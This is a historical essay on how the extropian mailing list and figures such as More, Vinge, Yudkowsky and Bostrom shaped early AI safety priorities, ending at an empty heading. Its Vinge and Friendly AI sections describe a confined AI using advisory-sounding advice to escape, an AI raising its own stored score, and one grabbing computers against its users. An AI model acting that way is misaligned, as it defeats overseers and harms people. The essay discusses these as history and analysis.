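# How techno-optimist origins shaped which AI risks the early safety community prioritized

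## Who were the extropians and what did they hope for?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of the field descends from a circle of people who met online in the 1990s and wanted advanced AI to arrive. They were techno-optimists, who believed that technological progress is the main route to a much better human future and that society should advance it. Most were also transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Their most active meeting place was the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, which the philosopher Max More led from California. The institute's creed, extropianism, was a libertarian and strongly optimistic branch of transhumanism. Several subscribers went on to form the early safety community, which gathered from about 2000 to 2014 around the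 mailing list SL4, the Singularity Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the website LessWrong.

The history of that community involves four kinds of danger. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers or users did not intend. The standard example comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was a member of the extropian list. As Tom Ough (2025) retells it in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, someone tells a self-improving system to raise a paperclip factory's output, and the system converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Misuse means people deliberately using a working AI system to do harm, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malicious software. Concentration of power means a small group using AI to gain control over others that it could not otherwise gain or keep. For instance, a president with a police force of machines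 would not have to worry about officers refusing an order. Present-day harms are damage from systems already in use, such as a lender's software that turns down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. These kinds can overlap, as when a swindler clones a voice to rob a pensioner, which is both misuse and a present-day harm.

### More's principles

More, an Englishman born Max O'Connor, chose his new name as a reminder to keep improving. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor to have his body frozen in the hope that later medicine could revive it. These details come from *The Extropian Creed* (2000), a critical portrait by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who subscribed to the extropians' mailing list. In 1988 More and a friend, Tom Morrow, printed 50 copies of the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*.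 They meant the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The mailing list followed in 1991, the institute in 1992 and a series of conferences from 1994.

In July 1996 More posted version 2.6 of the creed, *The Extropian Principles*, to the list (More, 1996). It set out five principles. Boundless Expansion meant seeking more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, removing political and biological limits, and eventually moving out into space. Self-Transformation meant improving one's own body and mind by experiment, and judging the risks without a state agency's help. Under Intelligent Technology, More looked forward to people merging with their machines and becoming "posthuman". He also wrote that resource limits were not fixed, since market prices encourage substitution and space holds far more energy and material than the Earth.

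The two remaining principles bear most on how extropians thought about danger. Dynamic Optimism required them to acknowledge problems without letting problems dominate their thinking. More had no patience with environmentalists who issued "irresponsible doomsday predictions", and he wrote that profound innovation excited extropians while it frightened others. But he also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", while refusing in the same sentence to stifle advancement. An extropian could therefore worry about a technology without abandoning these principles, as long as they sought a solution rather than a halt to its development.

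Spontaneous Order was the political principle. More argued that no group of experts can understand or control an economy, because market prices carry more information than any organization could gather. He hoped societies would evolve past democracy into a "polycentric system of distributed power", with the market coordinating everyone's plans. In an interview with the Ottawa Citizen (1995), he proposed private ownership of the air as a remedy for pollution. He added that extropians cared about the environment more for their own sake than for their grandchildren's, because they planned to still be alive. His *Extropy Institute information* (1997) offered the magazine's readers articles on how to abolish income tax and how voluntary associations could take over the useful functions of government.

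The libertarian element of the Extropian principles grew and then shrank. Hal Finney reread messages from 1991, the year he joined, and found Cooperative Diversity among the principles but not Spontaneous Order (*Re: The Extropian Principles*, 1996). By November 1997, More had added Self-Ownership (*Extropy Institute: New Mission Statement and Information*, 1997). He later replaced Spontaneous Order with "open society", which still opposed authoritarian control, according to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005).

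### Life on the list

A reporter for The Observer (1995) described the extropians' T-shirts, invented surnames, private vocabulary and handshake, in which two people linked hands and reached upward. Most of their exchange took place on an email list. In October 1996 the list's manager, David McFadzean, posted the welcome message for new subscribers under the subject line *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*. It described the members' common interests (life extension, cryonics, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and space colonies) and the list's rules. The list administrator judged quarrels under a private legal code, and an adjudicator heard appeals. Members did not debate basics, so anyone who argued for socialized medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect others to refute the argument and eventually ignore it. In a passage that McFadzean included, Finney added that it wasted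 everyone's time to argue "that governments are really good for us and that death is desirable".

It is hard to estimate how libertarian the subscribers were. McFadzean wrote that many of them used the label. Goertzel thought that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, but he took no count and was generalizing from people he knew and argued with. His own posts are evidence of some variety of opinion on the list. In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (July 1996), he objected that free markets drift into monopolies, citing Microsoft, and that the state is itself a self-organized structure. Eleven days later Finney, in the message about the old principles, granted that governments can count as examples of spontaneous order. The rule against debating basics was evidently applied less strictly to a subscriber who shared the enthusiasm for technology.

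The evidence for the first five years is thin. The list was once limited to paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss of the early messages to the burning of a library, after another subscriber told him that nobody had archived the early days. Finney's rereading shows that some individuals did keep copies, but the public archive begins in the summer of 1996. Claims about the list's mood before then rest on recollection and on documents such as More's.

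The members themselves noticed a lack of people who expected enormous technological change and thought it terrible. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Defining Transhumanism*, asked where such people were and offered three possible explanations. People may differ more in their values than in their beliefs about the facts, so that nearly everyone who expects such change also welcomes it. Those who expect bad change may prefer to think about the present, leaving optimists to discuss the future. Or most people may think wishfully and expect great change only if they would like it. The welcome message suggests another reason for who joined the list. It said that anyone who found the extropian goals immoral would gain little from taking part, so people who might have dwelt on technology's harms had little reason to subscribe.

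### Vinge's Singularity

For many on the list, the biggest change they expected was the Singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, popularized the term and wrote a paper on it, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He used the term to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that would follow. He saw four routes to such intelligence: computers could become intelligent, large networks could "wake up", people could link themselves closely to machines, or biologists could improve the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

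The fast takeoff hypothesis holds that a self-improving AI would go from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability in a short time. The argument for it came from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor in less time.

Vinge did not think anyone could prevent this. He argued that automation brings such economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also doubted that the machine could be confined. If it thought a million times faster than its captors, it would have years of its own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that led to its escape. He expected strict built-in rules to fail too, because they would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals,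 and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge's paper named human extinction as one possible outcome. In a parenthesis, he also cited the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom, could be so capable that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. An early text of the movement therefore raised the risks of both uncontrollable machines and states that can do without their people, though Vinge discussed the first for pages and the second in one sentence. He still professed "rampant technological optimism", but admitted that he would be more comfortable viewing the singularity from a thousand years away.

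Not all extropians accepted the theory. In 1998 Hanson edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, to which he invited Good, Drexler, More, Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others. More doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, because even very fast minds would have to run experiments and wait for results. Hanson pointed out that improvements get harder once the easy ones are gone. Both men doubted the predicted pace, but neither thought machines would stay below human level.

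### The people

Drexler was already well known when the list began. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the case for molecular nanotechnology, and in the same year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for it. Extropians hoped that molecular machines would cure ageing and repair frozen bodies, but they also knew that these machines could mass-produce weapons. Drexler gave the keynote to 165 people at More's third conference, in San Jose in August 1997.

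Hanson joined the list when it launched in 1991. He had trained in physics and worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA. By 1998 he was a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, and a year later he took a post in economics at George Mason University. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden interested in uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Bostrom, born in 1973, found the list in 1995 and was soon writing to it from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics.

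The youngest of them was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no formal education after high school age and had discovered transhumanism at eleven, in a humorous book about its eccentrics. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced an essay to the list. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" According to Goertzel, he reasoned that a computer smarter than people could work out life extension, nanotechnology and the rest for them. Within a few years he was arguing that such a computer might kill everyone.

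Some extropians did not measure success by its benefit to humanity. Goertzel quotes a 1993 interview in which the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, called the social effects of robots largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and More himself imagined benevolent posthumans. Still, Goertzel found the benevolence "oddly understated" in extropian writing, and critics have since accused the wider movement of having eugenic roots.

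### From the list to LessWrong

Bostrom wanted transhumanism to be studied in universities. In October 1997 he announced a website of academic texts. In *Foundations of Transhumanism*, Bostrom (1997) explained that it was needed because a student who proposed a master's thesis on the topic would struggle to persuade her professors that it was more than science fiction. Four months later he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, Bostrom (1998) said the group aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline and promised to publicize "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies. In his later history he recalled that the founders wanted an organization for people of every political persuasion, more respectable than its predecessors and free of the "cultishness" that critics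 saw in them. This is a founder's account of his own organization, but the messages from 1997 and 1998 support it.

Yudkowsky was planning an organization to build advanced AI. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked the extropians' mailing list how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had found their founders, volunteers and money. Before the organization came another mailing list, SL4, whose first message the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to 6 February 2000. Its name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find ideas about the future. At a Foresight gathering in May 2000, he discussed an institute with two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, and the Singularity Institute was founded in July. For years it did little beyond supporting his research. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive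 director in 2011, reorganized it, and it was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it paid for a few researchers under Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg was among the first, and Drexler came later. Ough, who interviewed Bostrom and Sandberg, reports that the early agenda was mainly the ethics of human enhancement, which transhumanists hoped for, but also included studies of catastrophes that might end humanity. As machine learning advanced in the early 2010s, Bostrom's group turned more of its attention to AI and largely wound down the enhancement work. The institute closed in April 2024.

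These discussions reached a wider public through two blogs. Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers, and Yudkowsky posted almost daily on reasoning, probability, ethics and AI. In 2009 his posts became the founding texts of LessWrong, a group blog open to other contributors. He wanted readers who could catch their own reasoning errors, because he had come to believe that humanity might get only one attempt at building a superintelligence.

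## Why did advocates of superintelligence begin to fear it?

From 1996 until late 2002, Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than any human in practically every field, as fast as they could. He later came to think that one might be a disaster, and this change of mind set the direction of the Singularity Institute. He published his plans at the time and later wrote essays about what was wrong with them, so readers can compare the two.

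Yudkowsky came to the subject through a library copy of Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled reading Vinge's sentence about human history reaching a kind of singularity and deciding at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months after reading it, he published "Staring into the Singularity". In it, he supposed that computers double in speed for every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. When he announced the essay to the extropians, he told them it would drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity.

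He was therefore asking people to create, as soon as possible, minds that he thought nobody could understand, so he needed some reason to trust them. At first he had an intuition that they would be moral, and in 1997 he tried to prove it.

### The race against nanotechnology

In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky described a technophile upbringing. His father used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to people who predicted famine and resource depletion. He learned to distrust anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, because he assumed they either wanted easy applause or secretly hoped to regulate the technology out of existence.

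His confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology. Some of his fellow technophiles thought defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, and a few spoke of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had held the advantage since 1945. He added that people could not secure even computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero. By the end of the argument he had realized, for the first time, that humanity might not survive. He recognized the danger of engineered plagues later, and he never thought nuclear weapons or armed robots were likely to kill everyone.

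Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* on a mailing list on 1 January 2000. He expected someone to develop nanotechnology whatever anyone else did. Yudkowsky (2000) called it the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, because a war fought with it could sterilize the Earth. He did not expect humans to manage the danger for long, but he thought a greater-than-human mind might. His goal was at least one such mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and artificial intelligence looked like the best way to get one. He wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," because by this reasoning every year of delay in AI added to the danger.

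He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for building AI before more destructive technologies arrived, not forecasts of when AI was most likely to arrive. He admitted that both AI and nanotechnology might develop more slowly, but he did not think anyone could count on having until 2020.

The danger that drove the Plan was a form of misuse, but of nanotechnology, and AI was the remedy.

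Yudkowsky gave other reasons to hurry in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of belief for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. About 150,000 people die every day, and he thought a superintelligence could end that. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay alive. He also thought delay would leave humanity with the same choice later, because someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence.

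The race argument explains less of Yudkowsky's haste than it appears to. In 1996, at least a year before nanotechnology worried him, he told the extropians to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He later conceded that, having discovered a threat to human survival, he decided to do what he had already been planning to do, "but now, with a different reason".

Yudkowsky wanted to build a "seed AI", a self-improving program that starts out less intelligent than a human. He thought no single project could afford to write one, so he proposed developing the core as open-source software, like Linux, with volunteers finding bugs and contributing ideas. He modeled it on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in tasks from game-playing to chip design. Companies would first use the new AI as a programming aid, because he thought people have no natural talent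 for reading code. Their profits would pay for better versions, the last of which would run on rented supercomputers. A nonprofit institute would fund the prototype, starting with one or two full-time programmers.

All this was to end with a program clever enough to "decide what to do next". The Plan's opening chapters explain at length how to make the program intelligent but say little about what goals it should have. Yet the argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology works only if the superintelligence protects people. If it might kill everyone, building it first only replaces one possible cause of extinction with another.

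### The assumption that intelligence brings goodness

Yudkowsky did have an argument that building a superintelligence had to be right. He reconstructed the 1997 version in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It begins by admitting that nobody knows whether life has any meaning. Call the probability that it does p, and let D stand for how much better or worse the world would be, if life has meaning, for having a superintelligence in it. In a meaningless world no outcome is better than any other, so there the difference is zero. The expected gain from building is then:

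p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = p × D

Whether this number is positive or negative depends only on D, so one can ignore the possibility that life is meaningless and act as if it has meaning, however small p is. He thought D was positive because philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find the meaning of life, so the problem was probably too hard for humans and a superintelligence would have to solve it.

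He had an answer for anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity was the right thing to do, so there was nothing to object to, or nothing was right, so building the machine could not be wrong.

The algebra is sound, but the argument leaves out the possibility that human lives matter a great deal and a machine knows this but pursues something else. D could then be enormous and negative. Yudkowsky missed this because he assumed, without writing it down, that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. In 2008 he traced the error to his idea of "right", which he had confused with an argument that would compel every possible mind. He also noticed that he had treated value as a substance that the world contains more or less of.

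Yudkowsky had a second, more modest reason for his trust. In the Principles, he wrote that nearly everyone in the past, including his own earlier selves, would have got the deepest questions wrong because nobody had yet thought of the necessary arguments. He expected that he was missing at least one argument of the same depth, and he wanted minds to exist that could find it. This is a fair point about moral knowledge, but it has no bearing on motivation, since someone can understand why theft is wrong and still steal.

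His 19 April 2001 revision of the Principles shows the assumption weakening. In one passage he still preferred a superintelligence to a superweapon because "at least intelligence can have conscience". In another he wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, which he still marked "probably true", and that such ethics would look like kindness and love, which he now marked "unknown". Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed to be reliably benevolent, had made things "a bit more complicated".

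In the same text, Yudkowsky described superintelligences that have no particular reason to be fond of people and break them up into spare atoms. He wrote that the superintelligences would perhaps be right, and that humans clever enough to follow their reasoning would agree and commit suicide. Even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he thought creating one might still be a goal for all to share, because dying in the course of making something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war. He could therefore clearly picture AI causing human extinction, but he did not treat it as something to prevent and still wanted to hasten superintelligence.

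Techno-optimism alone does not account for this. Vinge was also an optimist, yet in 1993 he named human extinction as a possible outcome. Yudkowsky also mentioned in the Principles that he had seen arguments opposite to his own, which held that nanotechnology was the key to the future and that a transhuman AI would inevitably exterminate humanity. A particular belief about morality set him apart from the people who made those arguments.

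### Friendly AI as a contingency plan

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky traced the start of his change of mind to a minor scruple. In 2000 he wondered whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. He first reasoned that in a meaningless world it would not be especially right to respect their preference. But such people would then have a motive to oppose his project and support one that did respect it, and he found the idea of a fight over the Singularity unbearably stupid. He also thought that Brian Atkins, who was funding the new institute, would probably rather live, and he did not want to take Atkins's money for something Atkins might regret.

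So he began to consider a fallback morality, which the machine would use if it turned out that pure logic gave it no motives. He thought the problem was a small flaw in an otherwise perfect theory and had no idea how hard it would be to fix. But the work changed how he thought. He could leave morality mysterious as long as he expected the machine to discover what was right for itself, but to write a morality into a program, he had to say what it consisted of.

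In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length technical proposal that separated two questions he had previously treated as one: whether people can create a mind that equals or surpasses their own, and whether creating it will benefit the world. He tried to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would make such a mind benevolent, and analysed how its psychology would probably differ from a human's. This difference matters because people tend to expect a clever, well-treated mind to be kind. They base that expectation on other people, who have evolved emotions, whereas a machine has no such emotions unless its design produces them.

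In the Principles, Yudkowsky explained that Friendly AI emphasized matching or exceeding human philosophical ability rather than specifying a particular kind of altruism. He also mentioned a "volition-based" version, in which the machine would respect the choices of every sentient mind. He still wanted the AI to find better moral answers than its programmers could, but he no longer assumed that it would look for them.

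Designing a superintelligent system raises several problems that ordinary software does not, including self-modification. A program that can rewrite its own code can also rewrite its goals, so good intentions at the start may not last. Yudkowsky later gave a partly reassuring answer on his website. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, a mind that can modify itself precisely will tend to keep its goals. This would protect bad goals as well as good ones, so the goals of the first mind smart enough to improve itself might determine the whole future. The reasoning also does not cover a cruder system, which might damage its goals by accident.

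Another problem is wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an implanted wire. An AI that scores its own success and can change the stored score may find it easier to raise the score than to do the work.

A subgoal can also displace the main goal. Suppose a programmer asks a system to prove a difficult theorem. More computing power would help, so the system starts acquiring computers and continues even when this harms the people who wanted the proof. Faults of this kind can arise even when the machine's owner means well, so choosing a better owner does not remove them.

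Yudkowsky had found the problem, but he did not slow down. In an early 2001 mailing-list message, he wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he had expected. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. Both revisions made the deadline seem closer. He had given up the idea of an open-source industry, but he still intended the Singularity Institute to start programming as soon as it had enough money. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he described himself in this period as fighting a rearguard action, repairing his strategy at every challenge and finding new justifications for the same plan.

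### The break of late 2002

Yudkowsky dates the end of that plan to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he credited an insight into optimization. A mind has a model that predicts the results of each possible action, and a ranking of outcomes. It picks the action that leads to the outcome it ranks highest. A better model makes the mind more effective, but nothing in the model determines the ranking. A designer could therefore give the same mind any ranking, and it would steer the world towards whichever outcome ranked highest. So he could no longer assume that a superintelligence would be good by default. Looking back at his 1997 designs, he concluded that they would have killed everyone, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything.

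He also changed his mind about whether urgency justifies taking risks. Until then he had argued that with so much at stake, he had to proceed on his best guess. He now thought that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller, and that being the best available project does not help if that project is still fatal. In his earlier ignorance, the only policy that would have saved him was to refuse to go ahead until he knew it was safe. He therefore had to say that he was not ready to write code, and he lost standing among people who hoped to build human-level AI. They gave credit for a working program or, failing that, for a promise to start one when the money came.

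These essays date from September 2008, about six years after the break and eleven years after the 1997 argument. Yudkowsky wrote them to teach readers how to reason, which favours a story with clear errors and a clear moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he said that he did not trust his reconstruction of the old argument and found it too painful to reread what he had written. The revised Principles are good evidence for the gradual, hedging stage he described, because he wrote "probably true" and "unknown" at the time. The evidence for a sudden break depends much more on his later account, although he also calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" on his website, which is consistent with it.

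In a post on 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky said he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence if anyone would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. Since nobody was offering, he was staying with AI, because "Moore's Law goes on ticking". A reader of the 2008 essay quoted this post and could not tell whether it came before or after the realization. Yudkowsky's sense of a deadline evidently lasted at least until the end of the period in which he says he lost it.

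### What he kept

Yudkowsky still wanted a superintelligence to be built, and for the same reasons as before. In the Principles he had written that he could face poverty, tyranny, child abuse and old age because he was working to stop all of them, permanently. Someone who expects one machine to solve every other problem will care most about whether that machine works. When he stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be good, he began to treat making it good as a design problem, but changed little else in his reasoning. Misalignment became his main concern because it was a possible defect in that machine, while the wars that had worried him in 1998 remained among the problems he wanted it to solve.

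Yudkowsky also kept the idea of a small expert team. In a note he added to the Plan after July 2000, he had replaced the worldwide industry of volunteers and companies with a private research group. He made that change for efficiency rather than safety, because he now thought a seed AI needed fewer resources. His later view that most designs are fatal gave him a better argument for a small team, since any one of many contributors could make a fatal mistake.

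The engineering approach became more mathematical. Yudkowsky described his longer-term research as trying to develop a formal theory of how a mind could precisely modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. Goertzel, commenting on the 2008 essay, pointed out that thinking about a problem because one does not yet know how to build the thing is simply theoretical AI research, which a fair number of academics already did.

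Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised a more practical objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one. Yudkowsky's small group had many competitors, and it had chosen a harder version of the problem and allowed itself fewer methods. Legg thought it would probably not finish first, in which case its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. He also doubted that anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete design to study. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness could not be added to a finished AI as a module, because a system that does the right thing has to be built that way throughout. He wrote that he had already worked out a handful of basic problems, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He also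 thought that researchers could not see what the problem required until they completely stopped thinking about their rivals and how much time they had.

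## Which dangers did the definition of existential risk count?

Yudkowsky had compared AI with one other danger, nanotechnology. Bostrom wanted to list every danger on that scale and compare them. He gave a talk on this at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, then expanded it into a paper. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice for the institute's readers, he suggested turning the paper into an institute white paper and mentioned that it gave particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. He thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins for comments and cited Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002.

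*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) dates the study of existential risk as a unified field from this paper. Scientists had warned of human extinction before, including Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein in 1955 over the hydrogen bomb and Carl Sagan in 1983 over the soot a nuclear war would put into the upper atmosphere. But they usually wrote about one cause at a time and worried mainly about the people who would die. Bostrom treated all the causes together and asked what each would do to humanity's future.

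### Scope and intensity

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined existential risks as those that are global in scope and terminal in intensity. Scope is the number of people affected, and it can be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly each of them would suffer. A risk is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if they die or irreversibly lose most of their chance to live as they want. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. His local examples were a recession in one country, which is endurable, and a genocide, which is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer was global but endurable, so it did not count as an existential risk.

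He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first part of this definition does not mention human beings. The Future of Humanity Institute later explained, in a passage that Bloom, Pace and colleagues quote in *Existential risk*, that if people evolved into another species or replaced themselves with intelligent machines, this would not necessarily be a catastrophe, because that would depend on how good the new beings' lives were. Moravec's picture of robots leaving humanity behind could therefore count as success.

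A danger could count as an existential risk even if it was physically impossible. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This could not have happened, but Bostrom counted the test as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. By this standard, a machine that nobody has built can be an existential risk if nobody can rule out that it would cause such a disaster.

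### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes and defined three of them with reference to posthumanity, by which he meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than people have now.

| Class | What happens | Example involving AI or another technology |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or design | A superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked |
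| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A world government uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power and halts technological progress |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a tiny part of what was possible and desirable | A small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilization gradually and irreversibly loses what people value | Machine minds that spend everything on competing displace those that spend something on hobbies |

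He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Someone could release bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and eat the biosphere, and he thought such machines would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against them. Governments would also struggle to police the technology, because it needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Nuclear war came second, followed by the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation that whoever runs it will switch off. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, just ahead of an engineered virus. Asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom.

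AI probably worried him more than its fourth place suggests. He listed flawed superintelligence again among the shrieks, a class he gave "substantial probability", and he never ranked individual dangers across classes. Still, the length of his entries supports the notice he wrote for Foresight. Among the bangs, superintelligence has one short paragraph, while nanotechnology has two entries of several paragraphs each.

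The paper also contains an early account of people using AI to concentrate power. Bostrom imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. If the machine arose suddenly and was strong enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers". He described a similar scenario in which the first person to upload their mind to a computer might improve it until nobody could compete, then stop anyone else from doing the same. Neither scenario requires the machine to malfunction or act against its owner's wishes.

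But Bostrom added that whether the small group's rule would count as a shriek depended on the group's values. He was judging how the rulers used the future, so if their values were good enough, their rule would not be a catastrophe, even if everyone else had lost any say in how they were governed. He even thought that a single power at the top might be the only protection against a whimper.

Bostrom's founding paper covered both misuse and concentrated power, and it ranked one kind of misuse above misalignment. But the misuse at the top of its list was of nanotechnology, as in Yudkowsky's Plan. Bostrom mentioned only in a footnote that evil people might exploit enhanced intelligence or that dictators might exploit surveillance. He noted there that hammers can also be used to crush skulls, and he judged both technologies well worth promoting.

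### The transhumanist ideal in the definition

Transhumanist values are easiest to see in the crunches, which need not involve anyone dying or even being unhappy. In Bostrom's example of "technological arrest", becoming posthuman proves too difficult. Even if people went on living contented lives of about eighty years for as long as the Earth could support them, this would still be an existential disaster by his definition.

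Another crunch was a world government that permanently stops progress. Bostrom suggested that a fundamentalist religious movement or an ecological one might found it. In 1996 More had complained about environmentalists who predicted doom, and Bostrom's list counted their permanent victory as an existential risk. He also included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species could no longer sustain an advanced society. He played down this risk because measured IQ had been rising for a century and he expected genetic engineering to make the question irrelevant long before evolution could have much effect.

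Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and did not want them to dominate anyone's thinking. But he noted that including them meant a humanity without technology could not avoid existential disaster, because failing to develop technological civilization would itself be one. This follows from the definition alone, regardless of how dangerous any technology is. A permanent ban on superintelligence could therefore save everyone's life and still count as a catastrophe, if humanity could not reach posthumanity without superintelligence.

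Bostrom treated temporary delay differently. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, even though he warned that it might kill everyone. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them.

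He also considered whether delay could be a disaster. Many people want very much not to die, he wrote, and would like the chance to become posthuman. If a good future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a shriek, unless medicine extended lives in the meantime or most people had their bodies frozen. In a footnote he added that on this view the 150,000 daily deaths, which Yudkowsky had given as a reason to hurry, are part of a disaster already under way. Bostrom left the question open because the answer depends on whose interests make a future desirable.

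### Harms below the threshold

The global risks that Bostrom considered endurable included moderate global warming, threats to biodiversity, a major worldwide recession, a dark age that eventually ends, a world war with conventional weapons and "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade". He called the last two extremely horrible and insisted that endurable did not mean acceptable. Yet he wrote that even the worst disasters of the past, including both world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In his view, they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species.

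Whether a tyranny counted as an existential risk thus depended largely on how long it lasted and how far it reached. A dictator who used AI to hold one country for fifty years would pose a local risk. Present-day harms are even further from qualifying. Biased lending software does local, endurable damage, and voice-cloning fraud does personal damage. Bostrom did not discuss such systems in 2002, but anyone who used his grid to choose a research topic would have found them outside the category he recommended.

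Bostrom turned the distinction into a rule of thumb called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome." He counted any outcome that avoids existential disaster as okay, so the rule gives no reason to prefer a just future to an unjust one if both avoid it. He acknowledged that people have other moral aims and meant the rule only to help them set priorities. But he ranked existential risk far above other causes. He contrasted work on it with "feel-good projects" and argued that a million dollars could transform research on it but would make almost no difference if spent on world peace.

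The contrast in funding was a reasonable point in 2002. Bostrom joked that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks, and a neglected subject can be a good use of money even for someone who doubts that it matters most. But Maxipok would put existential risk first even if it were no longer neglected.

### How much delay is a percentage point worth?

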